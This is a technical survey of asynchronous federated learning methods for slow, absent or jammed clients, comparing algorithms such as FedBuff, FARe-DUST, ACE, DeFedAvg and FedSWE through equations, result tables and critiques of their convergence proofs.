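In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same ideas to training large language models on machines of unequal speed or in different regions. Many built on DiLoCo, a 2023 method that resembles federated averaging. Each worker trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and an "outer" optimiser with momentum then applies the combined change to the shared model. The workers communicate rarely because exchanging results can take up most of their time. In an example from *HALoS* (2025) with 16 unequal workers in four regions, exchanging results after every step took up 93.7% of their time.

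*LACCO* (2026) cites earlier work in which some asynchronous rules designed for federated learning, including FedAsync, performed poorly when combined with DiLoCo. *HeLoCo* (2026) finds that when workers hold non-IID data, parts of a late worker's update can point against the direction in which the outer optimiser is moving the model. This may be one reason for the poor performance, because discounting a late update shrinks it but does not change its direction.

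Two designs from 2026 try to avoid producing stale updates at all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) never applies a gradient computed on an earlier version of the weights. Its server combines pieces of the model once a quorum of workers has delivered them, and it tolerates workers whose copies differ somewhat. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a worker with a slow connection fewer local steps, so that it is ready at the same time as the others. In a test on eight machines, one had a connection of 100 or 200 megabits per second and the rest had a gigabit. The seven fast machines took 30 local steps between exchanges and the slow one took fewer. Training reached a given loss much sooner than with DiLoCo, partly because machines exchanged their models in small random groups instead of all together. If the slow machine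 held different data from the others, the unequal numbers of steps would bias the model, as they do in federated averaging.

### When only the slow clients have the data

Both Papaya's phones and the simulations behind FedBuff leave open what happens when slow clients hold a kind of data that fast clients lack. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, built simulations to find out. Their model of the time a client takes is

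$$T = T_{\text{communication}} + C + T_{\text{per example}} \cdot N$$

where $C$ is the time for starting up and shutting down and $N$ is the number of training examples. In every round, each client draws the three times at random from log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. Measurements from one of Google's production systems, which trains phones to recognise a spoken keyword, show a similar tail: the median phone trained for 26 seconds and the phone at the 99th percentile for 270.

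The simulations used three tasks: recognising handwritten characters (EMNIST), classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) and predicting the next word in posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. For EMNIST, Hard and colleagues picked the 800 clients with the most examples of the digits 0 to 4 and removed these digits from the other 2,600 clients. They did the same with vehicles in CIFAR-100 and with posts tagged "math" or "c++" on Stack Overflow. A model can learn these classes only from the chosen clients, and its accuracy on these classes is called the "straggler accuracy".

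Each task ran under two latency models. In one, all clients drew their times from the same distributions, so delay depended on the amount of data and on chance, but not on the kind of data. In the other, the chosen clients drew from slower distributions. On CIFAR-100, where every client has 100 examples, typical times add up to about 49 seconds for an ordinary client and 110 seconds for a straggler. The data is split the same way in both models, so comparing them shows the harm from tying delay to the kind of data.

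The methods were federated averaging, FedAdam and FedBuff. The first two are synchronous, but FedAdam's server uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size separately for each weight. On EMNIST, the synchronous methods either waited for 50 clients or invited 60 and used the first 50 to respond. Every method received 100,000 client updates, and the figures are medians of ten runs.

| Method on EMNIST | Straggler accuracy, delay unrelated to data | Straggler accuracy, delay tied to data | Accuracy on all classes, delay tied to data | Simulated hours, delay tied to data |
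|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, waiting | 71.1% | 70.8% | 83.2% | 217 |
| Federated averaging, first 50 of 60 | 72.3% | 53.2% | 79.0% | 75 |
| FedAdam, waiting | 79.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% | 214 |
| FedAdam, first 50 of 60 | 81.3% | 55.8% | 80.2% | 74 |
| FedBuff | 61.2% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 23 |
| FedBuff with Adam and weight averaging | 77.8% | 79.4% | 84.3% | 28 |

Discarding the slowest ten updates was harmless when they came from a random mix of clients, but lowered straggler accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points when they came from the clients with the digits 0 to 4. Accuracy on all classes fell by only 4 to 5 points, so a developer who looked at that figure alone could easily miss the damage.

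Giving slow clients less work did not solve the problem either. In one variant of federated averaging, each client trained for a fixed time instead of completing a full pass over its data. The change lowered straggler accuracy from 70.8% to 57.8% on EMNIST and from 47.9% to 18.3% on CIFAR-100, because stragglers completed only part of a pass while many fast clients completed more than one.

Hard and colleagues conclude that FedBuff, like the other existing methods, struggles to learn from very late clients, but their figures allow a more favourable reading. Tying delay to data did not lower FedBuff's straggler accuracy on any of the three tasks. Its weaknesses were instability and modest accuracy in general. On EMNIST, for example, the 82.0% is the middle of a range from about 65% to 88%. Plain FedBuff also lacks the Adam optimiser that gives FedAdam its lead over federated averaging. When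 Hard and colleagues added Adam and used a running average of the global model's weights as the final model, FedBuff matched FedAdam's straggler accuracy in less than a seventh of the time on EMNIST, the only task on which they tried this combination. They also describe FedBuff as not discounting late updates, although its inventors recommend a discount, so their results are weak evidence about the discounted version.

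### Two ways to use an update that missed its round

Hard and colleagues propose two algorithms that train the main model without waiting for stragglers or applying their updates to it directly. In both, the server moves on to the next round after the fastest $B$ clients have reported, as with over-selection. But it keeps the sum of the changes from each round and adds the stragglers' changes to the sum for the round in which those clients started.

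FARe-DUST passes this late knowledge on through distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher):

1. The server stores the sums from the last $k$ rounds, with $k$ between 50 and 100 in the experiments.
2. For each new client it picks one of these sums at random, $\Delta_{\text{old}}$, and applies it to the current model to make a teacher. If $B_{\text{old}}$ clients contributed to the sum, the teacher is $w_{\text{teacher}} = w_t + \frac{\eta_g}{B_{\text{old}}} \Delta_{\text{old}}$.
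3. The client downloads both the current model and the teacher. It trains on its own data with the loss $F_i(w) + \rho\,\psi(w, w_{\text{teacher}})$, where $\psi$ measures how far the two models' outputs differ on the client's examples and $\rho$ sets how much this matters.
4. The final model is a running average of the global models.

A client without any zeros or ones can still help a model recognise them, because a teacher's output is a list of probabilities, not a single answer. A teacher that has learned about ones may give an untidy 7 a small probability of being a 1, and a student that copies these probabilities also learns something about ones. Hard and colleagues cite earlier work in which students learned classes that were missing from their own data. Every client also has to download a second model. The simulated times leave out this download, which Hard and colleagues estimate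 would add a few percent.

FeAST-on-MSG places no extra burden on the clients. The server keeps a second, auxiliary model $a_t$, which no client ever trains on. It holds each round open in the background for a maximum waiting time, which was 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) in the experiments. It then combines the changes from the fast and slow clients of that round, $B^+$ clients in all, into a sum $\Delta_t^+$ and works out what the next global model would have been if the server had waited:

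$$w_{t+1}^{+} = w_t + \frac{\eta_g}{B^{+}} \Delta_t^{+}$$

This improved model comes too late to replace $w_{t+1}$, on which other clients have already trained. The server uses it to update the auxiliary model instead:

$$a_{t+1} = \beta\left(a_t + \frac{\eta_a}{B^{+}} \Delta_t^{+}\right) + (1-\beta)\, w_{t+1}^{+}$$

With $\eta_a = 0$, the auxiliary model is a running average of the improved models, and $\beta$ sets how slowly it changes. A larger $\eta_a$ also applies the full set of changes directly to the auxiliary model, which increases the influence of the stragglers' data. The server delivers the auxiliary model at the end of training.

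The table below shows results on the three tasks when delay was tied to data. Each cell gives straggler accuracy, then accuracy on all data.

| Method | EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAdam, waiting | 79.8% / 85.4% | 52.2% / 44.2% | 25.6% / 25.4% |
| FedAdam with over-selection | 55.8% / 80.2% | 41.7% / 42.9% | 24.8% / 26.3% |
| FedBuff | 82.0% / 84.6% | 46.4% / 40.0% | 23.4% / 23.6% |
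| FARe-DUST | 91.7% / 87.0% | 51.9% / 44.7% | 25.1% / 26.0% |
| FeAST-on-MSG | 99.2% / 65.2% | 58.6% / 31.9% | 24.9% / 25.5% |

FARe-DUST is the more convincing of the two. It roughly matched or beat the straggler accuracy of the FedAdam server that waits, without losing accuracy elsewhere, and took about as long as over-selection. On Stack Overflow, waiting took almost 15 times as long. FeAST-on-MSG had the highest straggler accuracy on the two image tasks but became much less accurate on everything else. Hard and colleagues attribute this to their tuning, which aimed only at straggler accuracy and led to a large $\eta_a$ on EMNIST. The tuning also biases the comparison, because they adjusted both new algorithms and FedBuff for each task but took most settings for federated averaging and FedAdam from earlier work.

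On Stack Overflow, over-selection reduced FedAdam's straggler accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though it discarded the slow clients' updates. Posts about mathematics and C++ share most of their language with other posts, so the fast clients' data could substitute for the slow clients' data.

### Why losing a fifth of the updates can be harmless

Other experiments suggest that missing updates hardly matter. *Resilient Federated Learning on Embedded Devices with Constrained Network Connectivity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated poor network connections among ten clients. The experiments trained a large image model on CIFAR-10 and a small one on MNIST, with 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the clients unreliable, and each was repeated ten times. Some unreliable clients had too little bandwidth to send their updates. Others had slow links, so their updates arrived only every other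 round under synchronous averaging, and under FedAsync they reported once for every three reports from the other clients.

When 10–20% of clients were unreliable, synchronous training usually lost almost no accuracy, and on non-IID CIFAR-10 data it did slightly better than with every client present. Under FedAsync, stale updates did more harm than missing ones, making models less accurate and much slower to reach a given accuracy.

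The two sets of experiments agree when the missing clients are a random mix. Li and colleagues found that discarding 20% of the updates was harmless. Using the first 50 of 60 clients discards 17%, which did no harm in the EMNIST runs where delay was unrelated to data. Discarding the same 17% did harm when the lost updates came from the clients with the digits 0 to 4. About 14 of every 60 invited clients are stragglers. If all ten discarded updates come from stragglers, only four of the 50 updates used are theirs, and their share drops from 24% to 8%.

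The danger of losing clients depends on whether the ones that drop out are the only ones with a certain kind of data, and whether the same clients drop out every time. Non-IID data alone do not make random losses dangerous. Li and colleagues split the images as McMahan and colleagues did, sorting them by label and giving each client two blocks. With ten clients and two blocks per digit, losing two random clients has only about a 3% chance of removing all the images of a given digit.

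The finding that stale updates are worse than losing them rests on narrower evidence, because Li and colleagues ran their asynchronous tests only on IID data. With IID data, a late update contains nothing that fresher updates lack, so the server loses little by dropping it. But if a slow client has unique data, the server must either use its stale update or get no information from that data.

This limits how far one can trust AdaFL, the method that Li and colleagues build on their findings. AdaFL scores each client on its bandwidth and on how closely its gradient matches the global gradient in direction. Only the highest-scoring clients send updates, and those with lower scores compress their updates more. AdaFL cut communication by 71–78% relative to full participation and kept overall accuracy close to that of the other methods. But a slow client with unusual data is likely to score low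 on both bandwidth and gradient direction, and Li and colleagues report accuracy only for the test data as a whole.

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AFBS*, ran into this problem when they tried to filter stale updates out of FedBuff's buffer. They wanted to drop these updates because, when 90% of the updates in the buffer were outdated, the global model was sometimes worse than one that a single client had trained alone. Their first rule discarded any update that was both older and based on less data than another one in the buffer. To test such filtering, they gave each client a single class of images, with longer delays for higher class numbers. Only seven of the ten classes then contributed substantially to training.

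AFBS addresses this by grouping clients with similar data. Before training, each client sends the server a disguised summary of how often each label occurs in its data, and the server groups clients with similar summaries. It then scores the updates within each group and discards those of low value, so an old update is discarded only in favour of updates from clients with similar data. This grouping kept the mix of classes in training close to the original. On CIFAR-100, AFBS improved accuracy by up to 4.8% over the best earlier method and reached the target accuracy in a quarter of the time.

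## Removing the bias without waiting: ACE and its alternatives

A server can correct participation bias without knowing each client's speed by reusing a slow client's last report until the next one arrives. In November 2025, Chang and colleagues proposed ACE (All-Client Engagement), which does this. They found it by splitting the server's error into three parts and looking for a rule that sets one of them to zero.

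### Noise, bias and delay

Suppose that $n$ clients matter equally, so the intended loss is $F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F_i(w)$, and that the server takes steps of the form $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta u_t$. Ideally, $u_t$ would equal $\nabla F(w_t)$, the slope of the intended loss at the current model. To compute it, the server would have to wait until every client had evaluated its gradient on $w_t$. Without waiting, it has at best each client's latest gradient, which client $i$ computed on a model that is now $\tau_i$ steps old. If clients used all their data instead of random batches, the average of these gradients would be

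$$\bar g_t = \frac{\nabla F_1(w_{t-\tau_1}) + \dots + \nabla F_n(w_{t-\tau_n})}{n}$$

Let $\bar u_t$ be the average value of $u_t$ over the random choice of batches. Adding and subtracting $\bar u_t$ and $\bar g_t$ splits the error:

$$u_t - \nabla F(w_t) = \underbrace{(u_t - \bar u_t)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar u_t - \bar g_t)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(\bar g_t - \nabla F(w_t))}_{\text{delay}}$$

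Noise comes from the random batches. Bias occurs when the step reflects only some of the clients, and delay matters because the model has changed since the clients computed their gradients.

If the constant $L$ limits how quickly the gradients can change and $\eta \le 1/(4L)$, the average squared slope over $T$ steps obeys

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{4\,(F(w_0) - \mathbb{E}F(w_T))}{\eta T} + \frac{3}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert u_t - \nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2$$

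The paper prints an extra factor of $\eta$ in front of the last sum, but this factor cancels in the derivation. Small steps reduce only the error from noise, which averages out over many steps, and the error from delay, which does less harm when the model moves little between a client's reports. A constant bias remains at any step size, although the extra factor would make it seem that small steps remove it too.

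Bias also makes the effect of delay worse. While a slow client trains, the fast clients' updates move the model towards their own data, so the slow client's gradient is further out of date when it arrives. Chang and colleagues call this heterogeneity amplification. In their bounds it appears as the delay multiplied by $\zeta^2$, which limits how far any client's gradient can differ from the average.

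ACE removes the bias by averaging the latest stored gradient $g_i$ of every client:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i$$

Averaged over batches, each $g_i$ equals $\nabla F_i(w_{t-\tau_i})$, so $\bar u_t = \bar g_t$ and the bias term is zero. This works only if clients send a single gradient per report, because a client taking a second local step would compute that step's gradient at its own model instead of at a version of the global one.

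Chang and colleagues conclude that removing the bias requires every client's gradient, which is true if the bias must be zero in every step. But they define bias for a fixed set of reporting clients, so even a fair random choice of clients counts as biased. The errors from a fair random choice cancel over many steps, and two of the alternatives to ACE rely on this.

### How ACE works

1. Every client computes a gradient on the initial model. The server stores all $n$ gradients and takes a first step along their average.
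2. When a client reports a new gradient, the server replaces that client's stored one.
3. The server immediately takes a step along the new average of all $n$ stored gradients.
4. It sends the new model to the client that has just reported, which computes its next gradient on a fresh batch.

Suppose the stored gradients for one model weight are 4, 1 and −2, with an average of 1, and the first client now reports 1. ACE replaces the 4 and steps along the new average, which is 0. Plain asynchronous SGD would use only the new report, 1. CA²FL, an earlier method that also stores an update from every client, adds the full change in the reporting client's value to the old average. If it acted on every report, it would get $1 + (1-4) = -2$. Once the gradients stop changing, CA²FL also steps along the average, so its extra weight on new reports mainly affects how the model changes during training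 rather than where it ends up.

A stored gradient stays in ACE's average until its client reports again. If that takes $s$ steps, the server applies the gradient $s$ times with weight $1/n$, for a total weight of $s/n$. This makes each report's total weight proportional to the client's update interval, which is the correction Fraboni and colleagues derived. ACE does not need the intervals as input, and it adjusts automatically when a client's speed changes. In the two-client example, the model settles at 1/2, where the stored gradients of 1/2 and −1/2 cancel.

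ACE needs a lot of memory because the server stores a gradient for every client. One gradient for DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, takes 268 MB at four bytes per number. Storing gradients for 100 clients takes 27 GB, and for a million phones it would take 268 TB. In a second version of ACE, each client keeps its own previous gradient and sends only the difference from the new one. The server then stores a single average, but the total memory across the system is the same. Chang and colleagues also tried storing gradients with 8 bits per number, which cut the server's memory to a quarter with comparable final accuracy on CIFAR-10.

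### A convergence guarantee with a gap

According to the paper's main theorem, the average squared slope after $T$ steps of ACE is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Delta + L\sigma^2}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{\tau_{\max}(L\sigma)^2}{T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the batch noise, $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest delay and $\Delta$ is the total fall in the loss. No term depends on how much the clients' data differ. The theorem applies only if $T$ is at least proportional to $n\tau_{\max}^2$. Because each step uses one report, $\tau_{\max}$ is about $n$ even when all clients are equally fast, so the required number of steps grows as $n^3$.

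The factor $\sqrt{n}$ in the first term is doubtful. The proof treats the noise in different steps as uncorrelated, but if a client has not reported between two steps, both use the same stored gradient, with the same error. With 100 equally fast clients, each gradient is used in 100 successive steps with a weight of 1/100, so its full error is eventually added to the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Linear Speedup in Asynchronous Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Clients*, had raised a related objection to the analysis of CA²FL. They pointed out that the current model already depends on the batches used to compute the stored updates, so those updates are no longer correct on average, given the current model.

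This gap undermines the claim that ACE converges faster than buffered methods by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for the same number of reports, but it does not affect the argument that ACE weights all clients equally.

### ACED: leaving out silent clients

If a client never reports again, ACE keeps applying its last gradient. Suppose the slow client in the two-client example leaves after sending one gradient, −1, computed at $x=0$. The fast client's gradient, $x$, cancels it at $x=1$, so the model ends up at the slow client's minimum.

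A variant called ACED prevents this with a threshold $\tau_{\text{algo}}$. Each time a client reports, the server averages only the gradients of clients that received their last model at most $\tau_{\text{algo}}$ steps ago. If there are none, it skips the step. The reporting client receives a new model, which restarts its step count, so a client that returns after a long absence rejoins the average. If the threshold is longer than every delay, ACED is identical to ACE.

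Leaving clients out brings back some of the bias. If $n_t$ clients remain in step $t$ and $G$ limits the size of the gradients, the bound for ACED has an additional term proportional to

$$(\zeta^2 + G^2)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(1 - \frac{n_t}{n}\right)^2$$

This term vanishes in long training only if absences become rare, though Chang and colleagues describe it as vanishing. If a fifth of the clients are missing in every step, it stays at $0.04\,(\zeta^2+G^2)$ times a constant.

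In tests on CIFAR-10 where up to 70% of 100 clients dropped out halfway through training, ACED with a threshold of 10 steps withstood the dropouts better than ACE, CA²FL and asynchronous SGD. Thresholds from 10 to 50 worked well. A threshold of 1 left too few clients in the average, and thresholds of 100 or more kept too many old gradients.

### Accuracy compared with other asynchronous methods

In another experiment, DistilBERT and the larger BERT-base were trained to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The figures below are test accuracies averaged over five runs. "Uneven" means the mix of topics differed strongly between clients.

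| Method | DistilBERT, uneven | DistilBERT, nearly even | BERT-base, uneven | BERT-base, nearly even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous SGD | 49.3% | 62.2% | 54.2% | 67.1% |
| Asynchronous SGD, smaller steps for late gradients | 52.4% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 70.2% |
| FedBuff | 55.7% | 68.1% | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| CA²FL | 61.6% | 71.2% | 66.2% | 76.3% |
| ACED | 63.1% | 72.6% | 68.3% | 77.6% |
| ACE | 63.7% | 73.1% | 68.7% | 78.2% |

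With DistilBERT, ACE's lead over FedBuff grows from 5 points on nearly even data to 8 on uneven data, as the theory predicts. But most of the lead is already present on nearly even data, so participation bias cannot explain all of it. ACE leads CA²FL by about two points, roughly the uncertainty of each figure.

All methods computed a single gradient per report, which isolates the effect of the averaging rule but also removes the many local steps FedBuff and CA²FL normally use to save communication.

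Details of the simulations are unclear. For the newsgroup task, the paper gives both 100 clients with 500 steps and 20 clients with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, Chang and colleagues set ACED's threshold to 10 steps, which they give as twice the average delay. But if 100 clients train at once and each step uses one report, the average delay must be about 100 steps, and at most 11 clients can meet that threshold. The simulation must therefore have counted delays or reports differently from the published algorithm.

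### Smaller steps for late gradients

A server without enough memory to store gradients can shrink its step when a gradient arrives late, much as FedAsync does. Chang and colleagues describe a 2022 rule by Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, in which the server uses the full step $\eta$ if the gradient's delay is no larger than the number of clients training at once. For a longer delay $\tau$, the server either uses a step smaller than $1/(4L\tau)$ or discards the gradient. This prevents a single very late gradient from destabilising training.

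Alahyane, Comte and Jonckheere (2026), in *Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, object that such rules favour fast clients and lead to the wrong minimum. FedAsync's discount causes the same bias, but here it can be stronger. When two clients' delays both exceed the cut-off, a client ten times as slow as the other has only about a hundredth of the other's influence.

The theory supports this objection. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues proved in 2022 that asynchronous SGD can tolerate arbitrary delays. But Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues point out in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) that this guarantee leaves an error of order $\zeta^2$ that does not shrink with more training. Chang and colleagues list a bound without such an error for the rule by Koloskova and her co-authors. That bound can hold only if something other than the step size balances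 participation.

Delay is also a coarse measure of how useful an old update still is. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *FedPSA* that the model usually changes more in ten early steps than in ten late ones. Their server compares how sensitive the client's model and the global model are to changes in each parameter, and gives the update more weight when the two patterns are more similar. FedPSA improved accuracy by up to 1.93% over the best earlier method. However, by design it gives less weight to clients with unusual data, so a slow client with unique examples could lose influence because of both its delay and its data.

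### Choosing clients at random: DeFedAvg

The server can also choose whose updates to use, so that a client's speed no longer determines its influence. In Wang and colleagues' DeFedAvg, each client has a receive buffer for the newest global model and a send buffer for its latest finished update. Clients train continuously and may overwrite an update that the server has not collected.

In each round, the server draws a fixed number of clients uniformly at random, collects their updates and takes one step. If a chosen client has nothing ready, the server waits for it. A fast client finishes more updates than a slow one, but the server draws both equally often. However, the server must broadcast every new model to all clients, and the computation spent on overwritten updates is wasted.

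Each update enters the model only once, which avoids the problem of reused gradients. After $T$ rounds with $m$ clients per round and $K$ local steps, the average squared slope is on the order of $1/\sqrt{mT} + 1/(KT)$. In long training, doubling $m$ therefore halves the number of rounds needed, a property called linear speedup. But the theorem requires $T$ to be at least proportional to the fourth power of the longest delay.

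Wang and colleagues tested DeFedAvg on 100 simulated clients. Each client held two classes of images and ran 50 local steps per update, and the slowest took five times as long as the fastest. The table shows the simulated seconds needed to reach a target accuracy on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and on CIFAR-10.

| Task and target | Clients per round | Federated averaging | FedBuff | DeFedAvg |
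|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 80% | 10 | 438 | 199 | 103 |
| FashionMNIST, 80% | 40 | 212 | 605 | 197 |
| FashionMNIST, 80% | 80 | 444 | 423 | 236 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 10 | 934 | 394 | 332 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 40 | 1,541 | 2,009 | 684 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 80 | 1,495 | 1,464 | 787 |

DeFedAvg was fastest in every case, though only narrowly on FashionMNIST with 40 clients per round. It took longer on both tasks as the number of clients per round grew. Linear speedup is measured in rounds, and rounds last longer when the server has to collect updates from more clients.

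### Routing work through queues

Alahyane and colleagues analyse Generalized AsyncSGD, in which the server also chooses clients at random but may send work to one that is still busy. A fixed number $m$ of tasks circulates, each a copy of the model on which a client must compute one gradient. When client $i$ returns a gradient $g$, the server applies

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n p_i}\, g$$

The server then draws the next client at random, with probability $p_j$ for client $j$, and sends it the new model. A busy client queues the task and works through its queue in order.

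In the long run, client $i$ completes a share $p_i$ of all tasks regardless of its speed, and the factor $1/(np_i)$ gives every client the same total weight. The system still waits for slow clients, because if one client is extremely slow, all $m$ tasks may end up in its queue, and training then stops until that client finishes one.

How much this slows training depends on the probabilities. A client that needs $T_i$ seconds per gradient computes at most $1/T_i$ gradients per second, so the whole system computes at most $1/(p_iT_i)$. If five clients need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds and have equal probabilities, the limit is $5/16$, or 0.31 gradients per second, no more than a synchronous server would get from them. Probabilities proportional to speed raise the limit to 1.94, but each gradient from the slowest client then has 16 times the weight of one from the fastest, which makes training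 noisier.

The number of tasks, $m$, involves a similar trade-off. More tasks keep more clients busy but lengthen delays, because on average $m-1$ other updates arrive while a task is out.

Alahyane and colleagues use queueing theory to derive formulas for the number of updates per second and the average delay that account for communication and server processing time. An optimiser then chooses the probabilities and $m$ together. In experiments on EMNIST, this reduced training time by 29–46% and energy use by 36–49% compared with AsyncSGD, which uses equal probabilities and one task per client.

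The formulas assume computing times follow an exponential distribution with a known average for each client. Under this distribution, a phone that has trained for ten minutes is no closer to finishing than one that has just started. Actual training on a fixed amount of data is more predictable, so the best settings may differ in practice. Equal weighting does not depend on this assumption, because the server chooses the probabilities itself.

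### What each guarantee needs

| Method | Limit on the longest delay | Limit on data differences | Limit on gradient size | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | No | No | Every client keeps reporting |
| ACED | Only for the gradients it uses | Yes | Yes, to simplify the proof | At least one recent client in every step |
| FedBuff | Yes | Yes | Yes | All clients are equally likely to contribute |
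| Asynchronous SGD (Mishchenko and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | None, but an error of order $\zeta^2$ remains |
| DeFedAvg | Yes | Yes | Yes | The server draws clients uniformly |
| Generalized AsyncSGD | No | Yes | Yes | Average speeds are known, for choosing the best settings |

ACE is the only one of these methods that needs no limit on how much clients' data differ, but its condition on delay is hard to meet because every client must report regularly. DeFedAvg cannot strictly guarantee its own limit on delay, since chance may leave a client out for a long time. If the server draws 10 times from 100 clients, with replacement, each client has a 9.6% chance of being in a given round. Wang and colleagues show that, with high probability, the longest gap between a client's rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

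### Clients whose availability changes

Phones in one time zone may all be unavailable for hours and then return together. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues published FedSWE, a method for clients whose availability changes in ways the server does not know. A client's probability of being available may fall to zero at times, as long as its average over each window of $P$ rounds stays above some minimum $\delta$. The proof needs no limit on delays or gradient sizes, but it assumes a limit on how much clients' data differ and that availability is independent across clients and rounds.

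In FedSWE, an available client trains from the last global model it received and multiplies its change by the number of rounds since it last took part. A client that takes part in rounds 0, 3 and 4 uses the factors 1, 3 and 1, which add up to the five rounds that have passed. FedAU uses a running average of these gaps, whereas FedSWE uses only the latest one and so responds immediately when availability changes.

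The server then averages the models of the available clients together with $k$ copies of the current global model, and sends the result only to those clients. The copies are necessary if some groups of clients never take part in the same round. Suppose one client's loss is lowest at 100 and the other's at −100, and they take part in alternate rounds. With $k=0$, no information passes between the clients and the global model jumps back and forth. With $k=1$, it settles at 0, the correct answer.

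FedSWE was designed for absent clients, but its rule also covers a slow client with a fixed update interval. Like an absent client, such a client starts from the model it received after its last report and returns a few rounds later.

The guarantee is little help in predicting how long training takes, because part of the bound depends on how quickly information mixes between clients. For windows longer than one round, the worst-case estimate of that speed shrinks with $1/(m+k)^{4P+2}$, where $m$ is the number of clients. For $m = k = P = 100$, the values used in one experiment, the denominator is $200^{402}$.

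In practice, FedSWE worked within thousands of rounds. The table shows test accuracy with 100 clients whose availability rose and fell in a wave. MIFA and FedVARP store an update from every client, as ACE does, but work in synchronous rounds. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging over available clients | 82.0% | 62.1% |
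| FedAU | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| FedSWE, $k = 100$ | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| MIFA | 84.1% | 65.5% |
| FedVARP | 84.3% | 66.0% |

FedSWE did better than the methods that store client updates on SVHN and worse on CIFAR-10, while using far less memory. It did better on both datasets in a harder test, in which two groups of 50 clients with different classes of images alternated every 50 rounds. Xiang and colleagues suggest that after such a long absence, a client's stored update no longer resembles the one it would send. ACE would face the same problem, and ACED would avoid it only by leaving the absent group's data out of the average.

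## Jamming slow clients: how missed rounds lower an attacker's cost

A client can also miss rounds because someone is blocking its radio signals. Forssell, Björkegren and colleagues (2026), in *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks*, describe jamming as a practical threat that many in the telecom industry once considered a niche concern. To the server, a jammed client looks like a very slow or absent one, but the attacker chooses which client goes missing and when. Shi and Sagduyu study how an attacker who can block only a few transmissions per round would make that choice.

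They simulate ten radio sensors at different locations that jointly learn to classify the signals they receive. After 100 rounds without interference, the global model is 94.4% accurate.

### What jamming a single client does

When Shi and Sagduyu blocked one client's uploads, accuracy fell to 84.8% in the worst case. Blocking did the most damage when the client had unusual data, which the other nine sensors could not replace.

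Blocking the broadcasts to one client did far more harm, and accuracy fell as low as 63.1%. The isolated client keeps sending updates trained from its own last model, and the server averages them in as usual.

A model with a single weight shows how one client in ten can have such a large effect. Suppose the loss is lowest at 0 for nine clients and at 1 for the tenth. All ten losses have the same bowl shape as in the earlier two-client example, and each client takes one local step per round with a learning rate of 0.1.

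| What the attacker blocks | Where the global model settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Uploads from the tenth client | 0 |
| Broadcasts to the tenth client | 0.53 |

Without broadcasts, the tenth client trains until it reaches 1, and from then on it uploads 1 in every round. The other clients start each round from the global model $w$ and move only a tenth of the way towards 0. The model therefore settles where

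$$w = \frac{1 + 9 \times 0.9\,w}{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.53$$

The isolated client now has more than half the total influence. With ten local steps per round, the model settles at 0.15, because the other clients move much further towards their own minimum before the server averages.

The effect also depends on what clients send. If they upload changes instead of whole models, as in Google's system, the isolated client's change shrinks to zero once its model reaches its own minimum. The global model then settles at 0, as it would if the attacker had blocked the client's uploads.

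Blocking broadcasts does the most harm when it targets clients with good local models, which this example does not explain. A probable reason is that such a client keeps making progress on its own, so its weights move far from everyone else's, while a client that learns little alone stays closer to its starting point. Averaging two neural networks that were trained separately can give a model worse than either. McMahan and colleagues showed this in 2016 with networks trained from different random starting points, and found that networks with a common starting point averaged well.

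Failed downloads also did more harm than failed uploads in an experiment without an attacker. In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise weeds in pasture images from three sites and made one site's connection fail at random. Failed uploads lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, even when the site took part in only a quarter of the rounds. Failed downloads lowered it more at every site and every participation rate.

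The site whose failures mattered most, for both uploads and downloads, was also the one that trained the best model on its own. Its local model reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 60% and 40% at the other two. This fits the pattern for blocked broadcasts, but the site also held 62% of the training examples, and the server weighted models by number of examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the local model's quality from the effect of its weight in the average.

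### What it costs to silence a slow client

An attacker who wants to silence a client only needs to jam it when it sends an update, so a client with update interval $s_i$ costs $1/s_i$ jams per round on average. If the attack budget is $B$ jams per round, the attacker can silence any set of clients $A$ for which

$$\sum_{i \in A} \frac{1}{s_i} \le B$$

Shi and Sagduyu write this sum over all clients in the system, which must be a mistake, because the total would then be the same whichever clients the attacker chose.

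They tested the rule with six slow clients ($s = 2$) and four fast ones ($s = 1$). Accuracy without an attack was 92.7%. Silencing all ten clients costs

$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times 1 = 7$$

jams per round, compared with 10 if all clients were fast. A budget of 2 is enough to silence four slow clients or two fast ones.

With a budget of two jams per round, an attacker can jam 200 times over 100 rounds. That is enough to block every update from either four slow clients that send 50 each or two fast clients that send 100 each. Each blocked update takes one jam in both cases, but the attacker can block twice as many slow clients because it doesn't need to jam them in rounds when they send nothing.

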